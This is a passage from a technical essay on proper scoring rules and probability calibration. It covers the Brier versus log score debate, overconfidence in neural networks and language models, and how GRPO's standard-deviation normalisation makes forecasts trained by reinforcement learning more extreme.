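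The condition about knowledge is perhaps the least obvious. In one of Patton's examples, a forecaster sees a signal about everyday variation, which moves the outcome up or down by 1. Her rival sees only a crisis signal, which appears 5% of the time and means the outcome falls by 5. Both make the best possible use of what they know. The crisis forecaster scores better under loss functions that put more weight on low values, and the other scores better under those that put more weight on high values. The result of a contest between them therefore depends mostly on which values the organiser cares about.

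Estimation error can reverse a ranking too. Patton simulated a slow-moving series, similar to inflation or long-term interest rates, in which each value depends on the previous five. A forecaster who used the correct model, with parameters estimated from the last 100 observations, had a higher squared error than one who always repeated the latest value. The correct model did better under loss functions with more strongly uneven weights. Rankings also change in surveys of US inflation forecasts. The Federal Reserve staff had lower squared error than a panel of professional forecasters, who did better than consumers, but the order changes under loss functions that penalize overprediction or underprediction more heavily. Patton also cites Merkle and Steyvers, who found a ranking reversal in 2013 for forecasts of yes-or-no events.

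Patton advises telling forecasters exactly which loss function will be used to evaluate them, because asking for "the mean" or "the probability" isn't specific enough. This suggests that developers should train on the score that reflects how people will use the forecasts. But Patton cautions that with limited data, a different objective may give more stable parameter estimates, and the gain in stability can outweigh the mismatch. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (2021), Barendse and Patton later developed tests that compare forecasts over a range of loss functions, for cases where nobody can justify choosing one.

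### The dispute between the quadratic and the log rule

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether one proper rule is better than the rest. The case for the Brier, or quadratic, score rests mainly on symmetry. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, required the penalty for reporting q when the truth is p to equal the penalty for reporting p when the truth is q. Suppose two competing theories give an event chances of 1% and 0.1%. Under a symmetric score, believers in either theory receive the same penalty if the other is true. The Brier penalty is 0.000081 in both cases. The log score penalty is 0.0141 for reporting 0.1% when the truth is 1%, and 0.0067 for the opposite error.

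Selten proved that only the quadratic rule meets this symmetry requirement and three others, which Greenberg (2018) summarises in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. The rule must be strictly proper, the order of the options must not matter, and adding an impossible option must not change the score. Those three are hard to object to, but symmetry is more debatable. A flood planner could reasonably reject it, since treating a 1% risk as 0.1% may leave a town without a levee, while the reverse error wastes some money.

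Defenders of the log score appeal to its *locality*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits Shuford and colleagues with proving that no other proper scoring rule has this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose Ann gives three candidates for office chances of 40%, 60% and 0%, Bob gives them 36%, 32% and 32%, and the first candidate wins. Ann gave the winner a higher chance, so her log score is better, at −0.92 against −1.02. But her Brier score, summed over the three candidates, is worse, at 0.72 against 0.61, where lower is better. The Brier score penalises her for putting all of the remaining 60% on one loser. Bickel thinks students graded this way would find the result unfair.

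This argument doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. All three rules rank the forecasters in the same order on any single yes-or-no question.

Another argument for the log score does apply to yes-or-no questions. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores equals the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. The bold and timid storm forecasters tie on the Brier score after a hundred days, but the timid one gave the actual sequence of storms and calm days a probability about 6.5 times as high. Someone who trusted them equally at the start and follows Bayes' rule should now favour the timid forecaster by about 6.5 to 1. Bickel describes the log score as the only rule consistent with this way of updating.

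He also recounts an earlier exchange in which Friedman argued that a score should reward forecasts for being close to the truth by some proper measure of distance. Friedman showed that the quadratic and spherical rules do this and conjectured that the log rule doesn't. Nau replied that the requirement is hard to justify.

The most practical objection to the log score is that it gives an infinite penalty when something happens that the forecaster assigned zero probability, so a single such miss outweighs thousands of good forecasts. Greenberg wants scores with a lower limit for this reason. He was designing an app that trains people to make calibrated forecasts, and he worried that users would give up after one terrible result. He also argued that if one or two extreme misses dominate the total, it takes many more forecasts to find out which forecaster is better, and this applies to models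 too.

Clipping the probabilities, as Turtel and colleagues did at 0.1% and 99.9%, removes the infinite penalty but also some of the log score's advantage for rare events, because every report below 0.1% receives the same score. The rule is still proper, but no longer strictly proper, and it doesn't reward a model for distinguishing a risk of one in 2,000 from one in a million.

The choice of proper scoring rule mostly seems to have a modest effect on rankings. Bickel analysed five years of a Stanford exam on which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each question. The rank correlation between total scores under the log and quadratic rules was 0.991, where 1 means identical rankings. In an older experiment by Staël von Holstein, in which 72 people forecast share prices, the correlation was 0.864, and some participants' ranks shifted by as much as 50%. Alexander,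 Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, likewise say that rankings for forecasts of a single quantity mostly coincide, but they consider it largely an open question which proper score to use.

These correlations come from groups of people whose knowledge varied widely, and any sensible score ranks a well-prepared student above one who is guessing. Two versions of one model differ much less, like the models in the two-group example, where switching from the Brier score to the log score reversed the order.

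## Overconfidence from overfitting and from preference training

A training set records whether each event happened, not how probable it was. A model that treats similar cases alike learns how often the event happened among them. A large neural network can instead learn the details that distinguish each case and treat each one as its own group. In a group of one, the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and forecasting that frequency gives the lowest training loss. So training can minimise a strictly proper loss and still produce a badly overconfident model.

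### Overfitting under log loss

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in image classifiers with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, had an average confidence in its chosen label close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%. Making networks deeper or wider worsened calibration, while strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, improved it.

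In their explanation, once the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, its accuracy on those images can hardly improve, but its log loss can still fall if it becomes more confident. Raising its confidence in an image's correct label from 99% to 99.9% cuts the loss on that image from 0.010 to 0.001.

Overconfidence raises a classifier's log loss on new cases even when its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right on 90% of new cases. Its average log loss is 0.33 if it always assigns its answer a probability of 90%, 0.47 if it assigns 99%, and 0.69 if it assigns 99.9%, which is about as bad as assigning 50% every time.

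Guo and colleagues saw a similar split late in one training run, when log loss on test images got worse while the share of misclassified test images fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who picks the version with the best accuracy would therefore pick an overconfident one. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved what causes the miscalibration, but *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) describes overfitting to log loss as the main reason researchers cite.

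### How much one outcome teaches

The Brier score has the same problem in principle, because its minimum for a memorised case is also at 0 or 1, but training approaches that minimum at very different speeds under the two losses. When a classifier turns a number z into its forecast q with the logistic function, the slopes are q − y under log loss and 2(q − y)q(1 − q) under the Brier score, the same as before but with a single outcome y in place of the true probability.

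| Forecast for an event that then happens | Slope under log loss | Slope under Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.99 | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −0.0002 |

A negative slope means that training raises z. In the first row, the classifier is confidently wrong, and log loss corrects it about 50 times as strongly as the Brier score does. With a step size of 1, one update moves the forecast from 1% to 2.6% under log loss, but only to 1.02% under the Brier score. Training on the Brier score therefore barely corrects the classifier's worst errors, and the correction shrinks as the error becomes more confident.

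The Brier score does better in the last row, where the classifier is already right and nearly certain but log loss still pushes it further. If z could move freely, repeated updates on this one case would raise the forecast from 99% to 99.9% in about 900 steps under log loss and about 250,000 under the Brier score. A model that has memorised its training set should therefore reach extreme forecasts much sooner under log loss. These figures are for plain gradient descent. Many optimisers rescale their steps, which would narrow the difference.

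### Two losses that ask for timid forecasts

Developers can counter overconfidence by changing the loss so that extreme forecasts no longer pay. *Label smoothing* keeps log loss but replaces the outcome y with a softer target:

t = (1 − α)y + α/2

With α = 0.1, the target is 0.95 for an event that happened and 0.05 for one that didn't. Log loss is linear in the target, so the forecast that minimizes expected loss is the average target, (1 − α)p + α/2, where p is the true probability. For a 1% risk, that forecast is 5.9%, the same as if 5% of outcomes had been recorded wrongly at random.

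*Focal loss* multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the forecast for the actual outcome improves. For a yes-or-no event, it is

−(1 − q)^γ ln q if the event happens

−q^γ ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

With γ = 0, this is ordinary log loss. With γ = 2, a forecaster who honestly reports a true probability of 90% has her log loss multiplied by 0.01 when the event happens and by 0.81 when it doesn't. A higher forecast therefore reduces her loss very little if the event happens, but still adds a lot to it if the event doesn't. Her expected loss is 0.187, and she can cut it to 0.088 by reporting 69%.

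In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. On yes-or-no questions, the forecast that minimizes the expected loss is underconfident unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. With many possible labels, it can also be overconfident when no label is very likely.

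| True probability | Best forecast, log loss | Best forecast, label smoothing (α = 0.1) | Best forecast, focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 69% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 85% |

Neither loss changes which of two outcomes gets the higher probability, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but the distorted probabilities harm users who act at a low threshold. The harbour master who closes the port when the forecast risk exceeds one in seven would close it for a true risk of 1% if he relied on a perfectly trained focal-loss model.

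An analyst can undo the distortion if the model has learned the forecast that minimizes the expected loss. For label smoothing, she subtracts α/2 from the model's forecast and divides the result by 1 − α. For focal loss, Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive an exact conversion. But real networks also overfit, which makes them overconfident. This overconfidence may cancel some or all of the underconfidence that the loss produces, in which case the conversion makes the forecasts worse.

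On CIFAR-10, a ten-category dataset similar to CIFAR-100, ordinary log loss gave the best calibration for an 8-layer network. The best γ was 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer one, rising to 3 when the largest network was trained on a tenth of the data. Larger models and smaller training sets both encourage overfitting, so a stronger push towards lower confidence helped. When label smoothing was already applied, raising γ only made calibration worse. Across 30 further datasets, ordinary log loss mostly did better than uncorrected focal loss. Focal loss therefore makes sense only for a model that would otherwise be overconfident, and the right γ depends on how overconfident it would be.

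### Newer image models

Later work showed that large networks need not be overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks in the 2017 study. Within most families, larger models were somewhat worse calibrated, but calibration depended more on the family than on size.

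Some newer models err in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six architectures on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that the three newest were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Those two ECEs alone don't show that ConvNeXt was underconfident.

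The newer models' underconfidence helped on unfamiliar data. On a second set of photographs, which other researchers had collected by the original ImageNet procedure, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Every model's accuracy fell more than its confidence, which brought the underconfident models closer to calibration and moved the overconfident ones further from it.

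Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they didn't separate their effects. Label smoothing, a form of regularisation, would make models less confident, but it is only a possible cause.

### When a proper loss does give calibration

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition that accounts for much of this. A trained model is calibrated if and only if no correction based only on its forecast, such as reporting 80% whenever the model gives 90%, would lower its expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule. A calibrated model's forecasts can still be far from the true probabilities.

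This is true because, among all cases with a forecast of 90%, the best single number to report is the observed frequency. If that frequency is 90%, no correction helps. Otherwise, replacing 90% with the observed frequency lowers the loss. The bold storm forecaster fails the test because a correction improves her Brier score, while the calibrated but less informed forecaster passes even though her score is no better.

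Neural networks can't apply every possible correction, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for smooth corrections, which adjust similar forecasts by similar amounts. A model is close to calibrated if and only if smooth corrections can barely reduce its loss.

Even unlimited data may not be enough to satisfy the condition. In one of their examples, a quantity x is spread evenly from −3 to 1 when the event doesn't happen and from −1 to 3 when it does, and both outcomes are equally common. The true probability is therefore 50% whenever x is between −1 and 1. Logistic regression fits a single S-shaped curve, so it can't produce a flat stretch with a jump at each end. Minimising log loss gives a curve that climbs from about 19% to 81% across this range. Logistic regression could instead forecast a constant 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that forecast has a higher log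 loss.

A deep network can smoothly correct its own output with a few extra layers, so if such a correction would lower the loss, further training should find it. Błasiok and colleagues call this argument heuristic, but they prove that minimising a proper loss plus a complexity penalty produces a calibrated learner, provided the learner can represent these corrections and they add little to the penalty.

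The condition concerns the loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on the training data. These two losses differ greatly when a network has memorised a small dataset, and Błasiok and colleagues explain the overconfident classifiers of 2017 this way. The losses are nearly the same when a model sees an enormous dataset only once.

One result from Minderer and colleagues conflicts with this explanation, but less than it seems to. They increased the number of pretraining images 300-fold and found no consistent effect on calibration. For one model, the ECE was 0.0185 with both the smallest and the largest pretraining sets. However, all of these networks were trained on ImageNet after pretraining, and the ECEs were measured after a one-parameter recalibration, which removes much of the overconfidence that overfitting would cause.

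### Language models before and after preference training

Pretraining a language model comes close to the favourable case. The model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, by minimising log loss over a vast amount of text. If a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:", the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D are a forecast, and log loss applies to them directly. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on such questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training.

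Open-ended questions are harder to analyse, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and general knowledge with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the *base models*, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The small ones did about as well as the large ones.

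Nakkiran and colleagues extend an explanation from Błasiok and colleagues. Suppose a model gives its most frequent answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its log loss by making every phrasing of that answer a little less likely. To do so, it must already represent, before writing the first token, how likely it is to end up with that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. They conjecture that pretraining finds these improvements, and support this with partial proofs and their experiments.

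Standard preference training changes the objective to maximising a reward learned from human comparisons of answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a model might give two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, matching how often each is right. If the reward favours the first by 2β only because raters liked its style, its probability rises to 92%, although it is still right 60% of the time.

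Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers, also with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Because all three versions come from the same base model, this comparison is better evidence about the training objective than a comparison of unrelated models. In their wider experiments, models tuned to follow instructions were also often miscalibrated, and were typically overconfident.

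Reasoning before answering also made models poorly calibrated, even base models. On grade-school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always correct but made up much less than 100% of the samples, so the models were underconfident. This fits the explanation, since a model can't adjust the odds of a final answer it hasn't yet worked out. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

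### Stated probabilities for future events

Users of language-model forecasters usually see a probability written out by the model, such as "70%". Pretraining teaches the model how likely a writer is to put "70%" at that point in a text, which doesn't calibrate the number. If writers say 70% about events that happen half the time, a model that imitates them perfectly has the lowest possible log loss on the text but makes overconfident forecasts.

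In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues report that stated confidence correlates only weakly with accuracy and is a worse guide than repeated sampling. They also describe work on *linear probes*, simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's internal activity. The probes gave better-calibrated probabilities than the same models' written forecasts. Some of that advantage may come from the fitting, since a probe can learn from past outcomes how to correct the model.

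According to the same survey, leading general-purpose models gave probabilities above the observed frequencies on prediction-market questions, and the versions that reason at length had a higher ECE. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to long deliberation, which they say raises confidence without adding evidence. The probe studies lend this some support, because many forecasts were largely settled before the model wrote any reasoning. The contrast with the underconfident mathematics answers is less surprising because the experiments measured confidence differently. In mathematics it was the share of samples that agreed, whereas on the markets it was a number the model wrote.

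General-purpose models can also be too cautious. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that models revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when they receive news from after their training data ends. A model that revises too little can still be overconfident. If it starts at 90% and the news should bring it down to 40%, a revision to 75% leaves it far too confident.

"Probabilities above the observed frequencies" can describe several error profiles, which can't be distinguished by the average forecast alone. Suppose 28.5% of questions resolve to "yes", as in the set Turtel and colleagues used. A model with a bias towards "yes" might add ten points to every true probability, for an average forecast of 38.5%. A model that hedges by moving every forecast halfway to 50% would average 39.3%, because most of the events don't happen. Their errors differ at the top of the scale, where events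 forecast at 70% happen 90% of the time for the hedging model and 60% of the time for the biased one. Lowering every forecast by ten points would therefore correct the biased model but move the hedging model's 70% forecasts even further below the observed frequency.

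## How reinforcement learning pushes forecasts to extremes

A classifier's loss changes smoothly with the number it outputs, so training can follow the slope of the loss. This doesn't work for a language model that reasons before it forecasts, because the model reaches its probability by sampling a long series of words. Developers therefore train it by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

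The standard version of one popular reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't favor honest forecasts in the long run, even when the reward is strictly proper, because a division in its formula changes which forecast earns the most.

### One training step

The algorithm is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Suppose the training question is whether a central bank will cut its rate in March. The model gets news from before the forecast date and writes a group of four responses, called *rollouts*, which end in forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The developers already know that the bank cut its rate, so the rewards under the log score are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11.

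GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, −0.30, from each of these rewards. The results, −0.21, −0.06, +0.08 and +0.19, are the rollouts' *advantages*. The update then makes every word of a rollout, in both the reasoning and the forecast, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the mean does no harm, because it only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G rollouts, which leaves the update's direction unchanged. But standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This *standard-deviation normalisation* keeps the updates from different questions at a similar size. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.15, so the 90% forecast's advantage grows from +0.19 to +1.28. If the bank had left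 its rate alone, the standard deviation would have been 0.52, and the division would have magnified the advantages much less.

In mathematics, each problem has one correct answer, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards changes how much a problem counts but not which answer is favoured. A forecasting question could have turned out either way, so the division changes how much each outcome counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), which deals with rewards of 0 or 1, also identifies the division, rather than the subtraction of the mean, as the step that changes GRPO's objective.

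Each question resolves only once, so the averages below cover many questions that look alike to the model, of which, say, 80% resolve to "yes".

### How the division favours exaggeration

The effect is easiest to see in a group of two rollouts. Suppose the true probability is 80%, and one forecasts 80% and the other 90%.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 80% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, undivided | Advantage of 90%, divided |
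|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 80% | −0.223 | −0.105 | +0.059 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 20% | −1.609 | −2.303 | −0.347 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.500 | −0.545 | **−0.022** | **+0.6** |

Without the division, the 90% forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses about six times as much when it doesn't. The losses outweigh the gains, as they should under a proper rule. But the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so after the division the better rollout always gets +1 and the worse one −1. All that still counts is which forecast wins more often. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, make the same observation about groups of two in their work on a different kind of reward. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives ±0.71 instead of ±1, and an average of +0.42.)

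A forecast of 99% would also average +0.6 against the honest 80%. For any event that is more likely than not, the higher of two forecasts wins more often, so training keeps pushing the forecast towards 100%. The same incentive leads contestants to distort their forecasts when only the winner gets a prize, although training has this effect even if the model isn't trying to win. In a simulation described by Thinking Machines Lab, an overconfident forecast beat the calibrated one 60% of the time but scored much worse on average. If those two forecasts formed a GRPO group, the overconfident one would have an average advantage of +0.2.

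### Why larger groups only soften the effect

In a larger group, the sizes of the rewards matter again, because a terrible forecast gets a much lower advantage than one that is slightly below average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximate formula for this case. Let r₁(q) be the reward for forecasting q if the event happens, and let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of that reward over the model's forecasts. Let r₀(q), μ₀ and σ₀ be the same quantities if the event doesn't happen. The expected advantage of q is then about

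p · (r₁(q) − μ₁) / (σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) · (r₀(q) − μ₀) / (σ₀ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without the two denominators, this would be the true advantage, which is highest at q = p. Dividing by them has the same effect as changing the probabilities of the two outcomes. Leaving ε aside, training aims for a forecast with odds of

p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁

Ye and colleagues prove a version for questions with any number of possible outcomes. The target for each outcome is proportional to its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, again with ε added.

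Dividing by the standard deviation is harmless when the rewards vary equally under both outcomes. If nine rollouts forecast 10%, 20%, up to 90%, the two standard deviations are the same by symmetry, and with a true probability of 80%, the rollout that forecasts 80% gets the highest average advantage. In a group of two different forecasts drawn from those nine, the higher one would always get the higher average advantage, even if the lower one were 80%.

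Training makes the model's forecasts converge, and then the symmetry disappears. Suppose the forecasts cluster around a value f. Under any smooth proper rule with weight function w, the reward changes with the forecast at the rate w(f)(1 − f) if the event happens and w(f)f if it doesn't. The reward's standard deviations in these two cases, σ₁ and σ₀, are in the same proportion, so w(f) cancels and σ₀/σ₁ is f/(1 − f), the odds implied by the current forecast.

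Training therefore pushes a model past 80% even after it has learned to forecast 80% for events that happen 80% of the time. The true odds are 4 to 1, and the division multiplies them by another 4, so the new target is 16 to 1, or 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the target is 98.5%. The target stays above the current forecast whenever the true probability is above 50%, and below it whenever the true probability is below 50%. Switching to another proper scoring rule wouldn't help, because the weight function has dropped out.

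Bereket and Leskovec suspected that the problem extends to strictly proper scoring rules in general. They simulated groups of 1,000 rollouts for an event with a true probability of 70%. Normalised GRPO estimated the advantages accurately when the forecasts were spread evenly over the scale. It overestimated the advantage of higher forecasts when the forecasts were concentrated around the true value, and the bias was larger when they were already much too high. The pattern was similar under the Brier score. Ye and colleagues warn that on questions with more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes, depending on the standard deviations.

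### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec also trained models with four algorithms, using the log score as the reward. Two were versions of GRPO, one with the division and one without. The other two, RLOO and PPO, don't use the division. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the rest of its group, and PPO compares it with a second model's estimate of the expected reward.

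The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, it used a simple table of parameters to select one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, forecast whether reducing the activity of one gene in a real biology experiment would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. Each group had four rollouts, and the test covered genes that the model had not seen in training.

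| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUC, artificial data | AUC, gene data | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

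On the artificial data, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below. Rates spread evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, so a forecast of 99% is about 24 points too high on average, which accounts for the ECE of 0.239. Accuracy didn't suffer because every forecast was on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the error.

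The fall in AUC is a more serious problem than the ECE, because recalibration can't fix it. The model forecasts 99% both for categories where the event happens 55% of the time and for those where it happens 95% of the time. Training on absolute error causes the same loss of information.

These experiments isolate the effect of the division well. On the artificial data, Bereket and Leskovec also varied how often they reused each batch of rollouts and how tightly they limited the size of an update, and neither made much difference. The gene result shows GRPO at its worst, though. They tested all four models late in training, when the other three had their best validation reward, to see where GRPO's forecasts would end up. GRPO's reward had begun to fall early, so stopping its run sooner would presumably have produced a less overconfident model.

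Ye and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger system. Their agent, built on the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air, searches a news archive, reads articles and forecasts events from the prediction market Polymarket. They trained it with and without the division, using either the Brier score or the log score as the reward. Under both rewards, the division made the forecasts too extreme and both scores worse as training went on, while accuracy stayed about the same. In Murphy's decomposition, most of the damage was in reliability and little in resolution, so recalibration could probably have undone much of it. One possible reason for the difference from the artificial data is that training stopped before all the forecasts had reached the ends of the scale.

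### A forecaster trained on Polymarket

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* had already reported extreme forecasts. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, with the Brier score as the reward. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes.

After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and then gave a forecast of 0.000. Removing the division while keeping the other settings reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%.

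That is strong evidence that the division made the model's forecasts more extreme, but the shares don't measure calibration. Some questions call for extreme forecasts, such as whether London's highest temperature on a given day would be between 37 and 38°F, so 7.9% could be too few.

Without the division, some of the model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off in the middle of a word. The team responded by deducting reward for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. It also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group's mean and doesn't divide. For the final models, the team added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

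| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models were better calibrated than the original and o1, a much larger model, though neither matched the market. The ReMax ensemble's ECE has a 95% confidence interval of 0.041 to 0.082, so these results don't show which trained model is better calibrated. The ReMax runs also used twice the learning rate, and their results in the table use several forecasts per question, so the comparison between algorithms is rough.

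Most later forecasting projects leave the division out. Turtel and colleagues omitted it when comparing five rewards, so that only the scoring rule would determine what the model learned.

### Noise from single outcomes

Without the division, the average update points in the right direction, but individual updates often don't. In the two-rollout example, training reinforces the 90% forecast in four questions out of five, even though that forecast's average advantage is −0.022. The advantage has a standard deviation of 0.16 across questions, about seven times the size of its average. The average can be expected to lie two standard errors below zero only after roughly 210 such questions.

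This noise is separate from the bias that the division causes. The forum post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* calls the noise a solved problem. It compares forecasting with next-token prediction, where a good prediction sometimes scores badly because the next word was a typo. Developers handle this by starting with a high learning rate and lowering it gradually, so that the random errors average out.

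The comparison is valid but limited, because pretraining uses vastly more data than a typical forecasting run, which has about ten thousand questions. Outcomes that depend on the same election are also correlated, so their noise averages out more slowly than that of independent outcomes. A lower learning rate does not correct a bias that points in the same direction at every step.

Developers can get more training out of each outcome by asking about the same event on several dates. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks this way. Their agent's Brier score on new events was 0.626, compared with 0.668 after training on one date per event. These scores sum squared errors over all options, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions. The score improved by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the question closed and by 0.017 for those made in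 the last three days. The extra dates gave the agent practice with different evidence, but they can't have averaged out the luck in the outcomes, because all the forecasts for an event share one outcome.

Part of the noise comes from the rollouts, since the model learns only from the few forecasts it samples. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) avoids this noise by training a classifier that outputs probabilities directly, using a proper scoring rule as an ordinary loss. According to the paper, this has the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the extra variance. The outcomes are still noisy, and the method can't be used for a model that has to write out its reasoning first.

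### Which proper score trains more steadily

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", with groups of eight rollouts and no division. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of the best general-purpose models, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The scale is based on the log score, so training on the Brier score improved the log score too.

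Mantic suggests that the Brier score is steadier because it is bounded, which limits how far one surprise can move the model. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and two rollouts forecast 1% and 0.1%. If the event happens, the advantages are ±1.15 under the log score but only ±0.009 under the Brier score. In the earlier example, with forecasts of 80% and 90%, the advantages when the event doesn't happen are ±0.35 under the log score and ±0.085 under the Brier score. The rare surprise therefore moves a log-trained model over three times as much as the ordinary one does, but moves a Brier-trained model only about a tenth as much. This keeps one rare event from dominating a batch of questions under the Brier score, but it also means the model learns little from that event.

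Boundedness may not be the whole explanation. Mantic also found that larger batches tended to destabilise training. If noisy outcomes were the main problem, larger batches should have helped, because they average over more questions. Training was also unstable because the software that generated the rollouts and the software that trained on them could compute the model's probabilities differently.

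Developers who prefer the log score usually limit its worst value, but some ways of doing this reward exaggerated forecasts. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%. They show that this makes the score improper, because a model does better to assign 0% to an outcome whose true probability is below 0.1%. Turtel and colleagues also treated probabilities above 99.9% as 99.9%, which removes the gain from raising a forecast from 99.9% to 100%.

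### Rewards that replace part of the outcome

By November 2026, Mantic was using the log score again, in a mixed reward that Thinking Machines Lab describes as having two parts. The first is the forecast's log score for the actual outcome. The second is the log score the forecast would get on average if a reference forecast were exactly right. The reference forecast comes from a group of leading models that research the same question with Mantic's tools. The second part doesn't depend on what happened, so luck in the outcome doesn't affect it.

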